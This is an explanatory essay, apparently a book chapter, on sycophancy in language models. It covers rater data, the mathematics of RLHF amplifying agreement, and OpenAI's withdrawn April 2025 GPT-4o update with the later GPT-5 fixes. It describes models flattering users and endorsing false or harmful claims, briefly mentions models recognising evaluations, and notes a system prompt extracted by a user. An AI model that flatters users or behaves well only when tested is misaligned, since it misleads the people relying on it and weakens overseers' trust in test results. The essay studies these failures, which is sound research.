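This analysis of ratings has a gap, because a response that agrees with a user who is right also matches the user's beliefs, and a rater should prefer it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore judged the user's claim first. They used three collections of human preferences: hh-rlhf again; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries to study differences in values. A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a sample of 299 responses, it matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time.

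The figures below give the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive number means raters chose the more agreeable response more often.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
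| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. In hh-rlhf, the data that Sharma's team had analysed, raters leaned towards agreement mainly when the user was right or the matter was open, and much less when a moral claim was invalid. The earlier finding still stands, but part of the apparent preference for flattery was due to raters preferring correct answers. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because voters there favoured validation most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid.

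This check is consistent with only a narrower version of the claim that raters everywhere reward flattery and models learn it from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that ratings in a collection full of valid claims may favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree whether or not the user is right. The ambiguity explanation would then apply, since the ratings would fit "agree when the user is right" and "agree" about equally well. They did not train a model on any of the three collections, so this remains a conjecture.

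### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training can amplify even a lean of a few percentage points.

In RLHF, a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from the starting model, which has normally already been through supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, the starting model gives response y with probability p₀(y), and that response has reward r(y). Training adjusts the probabilities to maximise the average reward minus 1/β times the penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The parameter β represents optimisation pressure, and a larger β means drift is penalised less.

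This problem has an exact solution:

p_β(y) = p₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by Z. Z is the average of those weights over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Now suppose that the prompt contains a false belief. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the belief and 0 for one that does not, so that the average of A is the rate of sycophantic agreement. Under the new probabilities this average is mean(A · e^(βr)) / Z, where the mean runs over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the old rate, mean(A), gives

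[mean(A · e^(βr)) − mean(A) · mean(e^(βr))] / Z

because Z is itself mean(e^(βr)). The expression in square brackets is the definition of a covariance, and so

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Because Z is always positive, RLHF increases agreement with a false belief exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average exponential weight than correcting ones.

The condition is simpler when optimisation pressure is weak, meaning β is small. Then e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the rate of agreement changes by roughly β · Cov(A, r). Since A is either 0 or 1, this equals β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting), where p is the starting rate of agreement. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap. If it is positive, a little optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

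Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, every correcting response gets 0.5, and the starting model agrees 40 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the weights are e¹ = 2.72 for agreeing and e^0.5 = 1.65 for correcting, so the new rate of agreement is 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1.65), or 52 per cent. At β = 4, with the same rewards, the weights are 54.6 and 7.39, and agreement reaches 83 per cent.

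Real rewards vary from one response to the next, so averages can mislead. Suppose that agreeing always gets a reward of 1, while a correction usually gets 0 but gets 3 the one time in ten that it is exceptionally well argued. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. From the same 40 per cent start, agreement rises to 45 per cent at β = 0.5, but falls to 11 per cent at β = 2 because the rare excellent corrections dominate the weights. Similarly, a few very effective flattering answers can outweigh a higher average reward for honesty when β is high enough. A developer who checks only average scores could miss either case.

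### Why a confident model is protected

If the rewards stay at 1 and 0.5 but the model starts out endorsing the false belief only 1 per cent of the time, its agreement rises to 7 per cent at β = 4, compared with 83 per cent for the model that started at 40 per cent. The factor p(1 − p) accounts for most of the difference, since it is about 0.01 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Reweighting can only shift probability between responses that a model already gives, and the first model hardly ever gives the agreeing one.

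This protection has limits. Training multiplied the odds of agreement by 7.4 in both cases, and a sevenfold rise in a rare error may matter a good deal in a product with millions of users. The protection also weakens as pressure increases, and in this example the confident model would agree half the time at a β of about 9.2.

The formula uses the model's confidence after the user has stated a view. A model may answer a neutral question correctly 99 per cent of the time, yet agree with a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time when the user adds "I think the answer is X". Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often gave up correct answers when challenged, even after stating high confidence in them, so a model that knows a fact may still abandon it under pressure.

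### From raters' choices to rewards

Optimisation can enlarge a reward gap but not create one, so the gap must come from the ratings or from the way the reward model fits them. Under the reward model's formula, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that people prefer the first response. Suppose that raters pick the agreeing response over the correcting one 62 per cent of the time. The log-odds are then about 0.5, so a reward model that fits their choices must score agreement about half a point higher, which is the gap in the example. At β = 4, that preference would be enough to raise agreement from 40 to 83 per cent.

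Shapira and colleagues take all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. They prove that if people's choices fit the reward model's formula, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. The proof assumes unlimited data, so noise and small samples do not cause the bias, and a perfectly trained reward model would reproduce it.

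A reward model can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. If nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 1 per cent of the time, agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the rare heavy defeats pull the average log-odds down to about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction. Where people's choices do not fit the formula at all, the raters' bias guarantees a gap only if it exceeds the reward model's fitting error.

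Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or because they share the belief. The second reason suggests that training should produce more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because people who hold a misconception then judge whether to correct it. Thumbs-up buttons work this way, and OpenAI blamed a sycophantic ChatGPT update on its overuse of such reactions, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims, +23.4 per cent, also fits the conjecture. However, the three collections differ in much else besides who wrote the prompts, and nobody seems to have run the direct test, in which prompt writers and strangers rate the same answers.

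### Testing the prediction on reward models

The theorems assume a reward model with unlimited capacity, fitted to infinite data, and an optimiser that finds the exact solution for each prompt separately. Real training only approximates these conditions. It also updates one set of weights for all prompts, so what the model learns from one conversation can affect its responses in others. The formula for a single prompt does not account for this.

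Shapira and colleagues therefore checked whether the condition holds in practice. They used questions from the tests Sharma's team had published, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses supporting the user and 64 correcting the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion weights, then scored the responses.

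On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they only suggested one. Training on these rewards would therefore have discouraged agreement on most prompts but reinforced it on a large minority.

The next experiment tested the prediction about behaviour. The researchers split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the agreement prompts and fell on the correction prompts, as predicted. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

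The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth, assertiveness or length as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. A few prompts hardly contain a false belief. One is "What is your favorite color?", with blue as the suggested answer, and in one of the published templates the user suggests the correct answer. The 30 to 40 per cent is best treated as a rough figure for small public reward models. Companies' own reward models are often much larger, and outsiders cannot score responses with them. The split by direction is stronger evidence, because differences in style would not so easily predict whether a separate model's agreement rises or falls.

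### Removing the tilt

If the trouble lies in the covariance, a developer can try to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to keep agreement from rising above its starting rate, this one departs least from what RLHF would otherwise have produced. For a single prompt the right penalty is

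λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting responses. In the worked example this comes to exactly 0.5 at any β. Both kinds of response then earn 0.5, and agreement stays at 40 per cent.

The penalty does not reduce the rate of agreement below 40 per cent, which is a drawback if that was already too high. It also requires a detector for agreement, such as another language model or a probe of the assistant's internal activity, and the developer has to know which users are mistaken. Optimisation pressure may also lead the assistant to produce responses that please the user but that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

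They also think their result supports using feedback that does not come from people, such as grading by an AI model against written rules. But an AI grader may share the human raters' bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

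The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against such criteria for 20 values, and against opposite criteria for comparison. After 1,000 steps, the first group of models agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, and the second group 36.9 per cent. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, with the largest difference, six points, for supportiveness. The differences grew during training, as the reweighting formula predicts. But the average difference of three points is modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they looked likely to encourage agreement. With 20 values picked at random, the first group's rate was higher for some values and lower for others.

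### How common sycophancy is now

The most widely cited survey covers personal advice. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 queries from three sources and measured how often each model affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do. They report that, across the models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

That figure looks like a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On open-ended requests for advice, human respondents affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate there was zero by construction, so a percentage increase over it cannot be calculated. The third source was statements about harmful or dishonest acts,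 such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed the act 47 per cent of the time, and the headline results give no human comparison.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a much lower figure. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. An automatic classifier flagged sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the guidance conversations, which implies that they account for about a third of those flagged as sycophantic.

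The 9 per cent and 51 per cent figures are compatible. Cheng's team chose posts in which the user was widely thought to be wrong, whereas most people who ask Claude about their health or career have done nothing that calls for a rebuke. Anthropic also used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade Claude, and checked only a small subset of the results by hand. The differences between subjects are probably more reliable than the overall rate.

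User pushback partly explains why Claude was more sycophantic in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent on average elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. Anthropic thinks that pushback combined with a one-sided account makes it harder for a model trained to be empathetic to stay neutral. For training, it built artificial relationship conversations around these patterns, had Claude write two responses to each, and used a second copy of Claude to grade them against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other subjects too. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the drop.

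Models now differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Without any personal context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This is consistent with Jain's team's findings on memory profiles. Models also gave way more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement, at an average of 34.2 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for users who seemed open to it.

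### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where public opinion was against them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

People who received affirmation felt more in the right, by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, though this drop was smallest in the live conversations, at about half a point. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

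The first experiment, with 804 participants, also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who replaces "You poor thing, of course you were right" with "Your actions were justified" therefore probably doesn't weaken the reply's effect on the user. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not weaken the effect either, even though they trusted the AI less.

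Participants nonetheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return. If a company used those ratings as a reward, the reward gap would be positive and, by the covariance result, training would make affirming replies more common.

### Whether agreement is an error at all

One could object that users want agreement and flattery. They are adults who ask for support as well as facts, and a company that gives them what they rate highly is serving them. A model that contradicts a grieving widow or a confident expert for the sake of balance is also a bad assistant.

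Part of the objection is correct, and the better measurements now allow for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only if the claim calls for correction or qualification, and they treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error. A model trained merely to disagree would rightly do badly by this standard.

The rest of the objection assumes that people know what they are getting. In Cheng's experiments, participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They wanted an outside opinion, got their own opinion back, and rated it highly, believing it was independent. Their ratings are therefore poor evidence of what they wanted. People also give these ratings right after reading the response, before their failure to apologise has had any consequences.

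However, the experiments do not prove that the users were harmed. No one established who had been at fault in the live conversations, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also compared a chatbot that affirmed with one that disapproved, without a neutral condition, so an unknown part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues report that readers tended to take replies meant to be neutral as approval. This explains why they left out a neutral condition, but the two effects still cannot be separated.

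Questions of faith and value are harder to score because evidence cannot settle them, so Bhattacharjee's team gives such claims a separate label. Anthropic's classifier assessed whether a model was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise proportionate and spoke frankly. It found the most sycophancy in conversations about spirituality, at 38 per cent. Some of those cases may be flattery, but in others the model may simply have declined to argue with a person about their religion, which many users would consider polite.

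## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The company explained the problem briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and much more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers rarely describe their own training mistakes at such length. The case is also a good test of the argument about ratings, because OpenAI thinks a new reward based on users' reactions was part of the cause.

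### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April to make the model's default personality more intuitive. It had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024. It expected users to notice little and did not announce the change, although about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Users noticed the change quickly. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted a Reddit user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". GPT-4o called the plan "genius" and, according to the user, advised putting $30,000 into it. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some replies that users reported could have endangered people who were ill.

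OpenAI monitored early use and read feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong with the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which was the quickest fix available. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Other accounts give slightly different dates. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares date the new prompt to 28 April, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) dates the rollback to 29 April. These differences are probably trivial. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written by 28 April that the repair went out "last night", which fits a change made late on Sunday, 27 April. A rollback that started on Monday and took a day would have ended on the 29th.

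### The cause according to OpenAI

OpenAI builds an update by separately testing many small changes to training, then combining them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

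OpenAI gives the most detail about a change to the reward. During reinforcement learning, it scores responses using several weighted signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

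The formula for how RLHF amplifies a preference can illustrate this explanation with invented numbers. Suppose the old mixture of signals scored agreeing with a mistaken user 0.2 points below correcting them, and each of three changes raised the score for agreeing by 0.1. Suppose also that the model agrees 40 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, and that the optimisation pressure β is 4. Under the old mixture, training lowers agreement to 23 per cent. With only one of the changes, training lowers it to 31 per cent. With all three, agreeing scores 0.1 points above correcting, and training raises agreement to 50 per cent.

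In this example, even a single change makes the finished model eight percentage points worse than the previous release. A direct measurement of agreement could have detected that, but general quality tests might well miss it, particularly if the same change improved the answers in other ways.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and hedged nearly every part of it. OpenAI did not report a controlled experiment, which would retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compare how often the resulting models flatter users. It also did not describe the primary signal or publish the weights before and after the update. It was even more cautious about the role of memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

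OpenAI's two reports on the update don't make clear how new its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In the first, OpenAI described such ratings as an ordinary part of training its models, and blamed the update on too much attention to "short-term feedback". In the second, it wrote that the update had introduced a reward signal based on the ratings. Willison was surprised that the company seemed not to have used them this way before, since it had been collecting them for years. OpenAI may previously have used them only to evaluate models or to select training examples.

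If OpenAI is right, the mixture of rewards favoured flattery, so rewards mainly explain the update's sycophancy. Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behaviour, came close to saying this when she told Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" in its use of feedback. It is unknown how much the model also flattered users in situations that users had never rated.

### Why the tests did not catch it

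OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic" and a rule against changing the factual part of an answer because of how a user phrases the question. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the checks a model had to pass before release.

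OpenAI's checks included offline evaluations, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. A model that praises someone's bad business plan is not helping a malicious user or breaking a rule about weapons or fraud.

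OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. The users who got the new version liked it. This was not fully independent support for the update, because the company judged the test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of judgment it had just added to the reward. The test therefore partly measured how much better training had made the model at earning approval. The result could have been predicted from Cheng's experiments, in which participants rated affirming replies higher than critical ones.

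The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model felt "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good scores and satisfied users. It released the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

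Georgetown Law looks for the cause in earlier events at OpenAI. Its brief cites the departure of many safety researchers during the previous year and an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These changes may have contributed, but the evidence linking them to the update is circumstantial. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. More time for the existing tests would not have changed that, though a larger safety staff might have written such a test.

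In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to try some models on volunteers first. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop using thumbs-up reactions as a reward. That change may help with flattery that people tire of after a week. However, Cheng's participants were more likely to say they would return to the chatbot that affirmed them, so a measure of loyalty could favour the same answers as the thumbs-up reactions did.

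### What a new prompt can repair

Willison published the system prompts from before and after the repair, which a user known as Pliny had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had originally told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of the conversation, and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." It had also asked for natural conversation and genuine curiosity. In the replacement, OpenAI removed the instruction to match the user, asked for warmth together with honesty, and told the model, "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

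The old wording is an instruction to mirror the user, not to praise or agree with them. But "preference" is less precise than "tone", and a model already inclined to please might go from matching a user's preferences to offering opinions the user would like to hear.

People at OpenAI disagreed in public about how much the prompt mattered. McLaughlin wrote that the system message used at launch had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found a fix. OpenAI later said that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and Willison noted reports that the line was much older than the update. If those reports are right, the line cannot by itself explain a change that began on 24 April. The new weights could still have behaved worse with that line than with a plainer prompt.

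OpenAI could test whether training or the prompt caused the sycophancy by running the old and new weights under both the old and new prompts, then counting the sycophantic answers in each of the four combinations. If the new weights produced such answers under both prompts and the old weights under neither, training would be to blame. If only the new weights under the old prompt did so, the combination would be to blame. OpenAI published no such test. It wrote that the new prompt had softened much of the effect, but it began to withdraw the model the next day, so it evidently did not think the prompt was enough.

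A system prompt was still useful for the repair, because OpenAI could write one in an evening, apply it to every conversation and reverse it if it went wrong, whereas even restoring an old model took a day. But a new prompt doesn't change the weights, so the tendencies that training produced remain. They can therefore reappear in products that other businesses build on the same weights with their own system prompts.

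A prompt also can't give the model judgment it lacks. An instruction to avoid "ungrounded" praise helps only as far as the model can tell which praise is ungrounded. That is easy with excrement on a stick, but much harder with a plausible business plan that rests on one false assumption. The instruction also does little for a model that knows the right answer but abandons it when the user objects, as Sharma's team found assistants doing.

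### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training itself. It wrote new tests for sycophancy and added training examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, then taught the model not to. Soares's hypothetical model, which had learned to flatter because its ratings never distinguished flattery from help, would need such examples. In its announcement, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them.

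In *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on the benchmark site Wizwand, GPT-4o scores 14.5, the main version of GPT-5 scores 5.2, and the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering scores 4. A second Wizwand table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, reports that sycophancy in live use fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI treated the live results as preliminary.

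The baseline of 14.5 per cent presumably applies to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update. If so, the rollback reduced the model's flattery but left a fair amount of it. That would fit the evidence that assistants were sycophantic well before April 2025.

Many users disliked the change. OpenAI had planned to retire its older models when it released GPT-5, but people who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold and its answers short. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that just over 24 hours later the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return. Evaluators at Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, also slightly preferred GPT-4o when they compared the two. The company described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a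 polite professional".

OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Tangermann's headline describes the same change as more sycophantic. Both descriptions are defensible. Telling someone that a poor question is a good one only just counts as sycophancy by the definition used here, and OpenAI's tests evidently either did not count such praise as flattery or counted it too rarely to matter.

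The substance of an answer probably matters more than such openings, since tone made no significant difference when Cheng's team varied it. A GPT-5 that says "great start" and then explains why the plan will fail is a smaller problem than a dry one that endorses the plan. But OpenAI had conceded at the launch that making a model less sycophantic can reduce user satisfaction, and within days it was adjusting the model to regain some of it. OpenAI was again changing a model in response to users' first reactions, after blaming the April failure partly on too much attention to short-term feedback.

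### Developers' scores since then

Anthropic has published similar comparisons. The online fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026) records Anthropic's claim that the Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in Petri, a set of automated tests. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the testing report it published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved". The table shows these claims alongside OpenAI's figures and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 in personal guidance.

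| Newer model | Compared with | Change in sycophancy, as the developer reports it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main version | GPT-4o | 14.5% to 5.2% on targeted prompts |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | GPT-4o | 14.5% to 4% on targeted prompts |
| GPT-5, early live test | GPT-4o | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–85% lower |
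| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About half as frequent in relationship guidance |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Markedly improved" |

Every row shows a fall in sycophancy, but readers cannot compare the rows with one another or use them to rank Claude against GPT. Each company wrote its own prompts and defined sycophancy in its own way, and a fall of 80 per cent means little without the starting rate.

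The newest system cards report broader results that are less directly about flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated long conversations with difficult users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reports how often the model's messages complied with OpenAI's safety policies. Astra complied more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. These conversations are much closer to the dangerous cases of April 2025 than a quiz about facts is. But a reply can comply with every safety policy and still flatter the user about a novel or a lawsuit.

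Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out the same month, reports mental health results similar to those of the previous Opus model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims the model has the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The audit also covers areas such as irreversible actions and respect for limits, so the overall score could be a record even if sycophancy had not changed.

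### Whether the repairs only hide the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares expected scores like these. In August 2025 they wrote that AI companies would probably find ways to make chatbots feed fewer delusions, because the publicity was damaging and current techniques are good at suppressing visible faults. They thought such patches only "push the weirdness further from view". Whatever produced the fault would remain in the weights and cause another one elsewhere, and the companies would have to fix each one as it appeared.

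Stated this way, the claim is hard to test because it fits either outcome. If flattery persists, the companies have failed to remove it, and if it disappears, they have only hidden it. But the part about current models can be tested, because hiding the tendency and removing it should have different effects in new situations. A model that has only learned not to flatter people on certain kinds of prompt should still flatter them on others, while a model whose underlying tendency has changed should flatter less even in conversations the developers never anticipated.

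*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows convincingly that OpenAI's quick repairs were inadequate, but it came too early to judge GPT-5's new training against over-agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sycophancy continued after the new prompt of April 2025, and that it was still easy in July to get models to feed delusions. By July OpenAI had changed the prompt and restored an older model, but it had not yet released GPT-5. Only their last example, from 19 August, is from after that release.

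Later results give some support to the view that retraining does more than hide sycophancy. If GPT-5 had learned only to pass OpenAI's targeted tests, sycophancy should have fallen less in live use than on the test prompts. For the main version, it fell by 64 per cent on the test prompts and by 69 and 75 per cent in live use. Anthropic built its training conversations for Opus 4.7 around relationships, and the model became less sycophantic on other subjects too. Both companies measured these results with their own classifiers, which could miss subtler flattery in every setting.

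An outside test is less encouraging than the developers' results. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* reports a higher sycophancy rate for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o on a public benchmark, at 53 against 34. If each rate comes from 100 independent cases, a 19-point gap is unlikely to be chance. This is a single small benchmark in a machine-generated table, so it doesn't overturn the developers' results, but it does show that whether sycophancy appears to rise or fall depends on the test.

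In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), Gubailovsky reports that Stanford researchers tracked the known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses grew, including agreeing with the user. Invented references had also looked like a stubborn leftover of pretraining, but developers can check automatically whether a reference exists, and users dislike fake ones, whereas undeserved agreement is harder to detect and users often like it.

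Overcorrection is another sign to look for. Anthropic qualified its praise of Sonnet 5 with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests needless discouragement. Suppose a model endorses 40 per cent of users' false claims and 90 per cent of their true ones. If training lowers those figures to 20 and 70, the model agrees less often, but its ability to tell true claims from false has hardly changed. Its judgment has improved if the first figure falls to 20 and the second stays at 90. A sycophancy score that counts only false claims would be the same in both cases, so developers who want to show that they have done more than suppress a symptom should publish both rates.

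Yudkowsky and Soares also predicted that more capable models would eventually behave well only because they recognised a test. Some of the conditions for this now exist. OpenAI has warned that signs of evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested) limit what its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra can show. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company reported more such signs in the following version. Neither finding concerns sycophancy, and there is no evidence that any model has hidden flattery from its testers. But the more easily models recognise tests, the less reliable a low score on targeted prompts is, and the more developers will need to measure flattery in ordinary conversations, as OpenAI did in its early live test of GPT-5.

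## Goblin metaphors in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o update partly on a reward, but published no measurement of how that reward scored flattery. A year later, it published such a measurement for another habit. Its GPT-5 models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training for one optional ChatGPT personality.

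### How common the goblins became

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

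A rise of 175 per cent means the word "goblin" appeared 2.75 times as often, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. If one answer in 10,000 contained the word before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have afterwards. The company was not especially alarmed, but it investigated again after releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when the increase was larger. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users were by then complaining that "goblin" turned up in "almost every conversation".

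This time OpenAI found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting added a system prompt telling the model to be a nerdy, playful and wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

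- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
- ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

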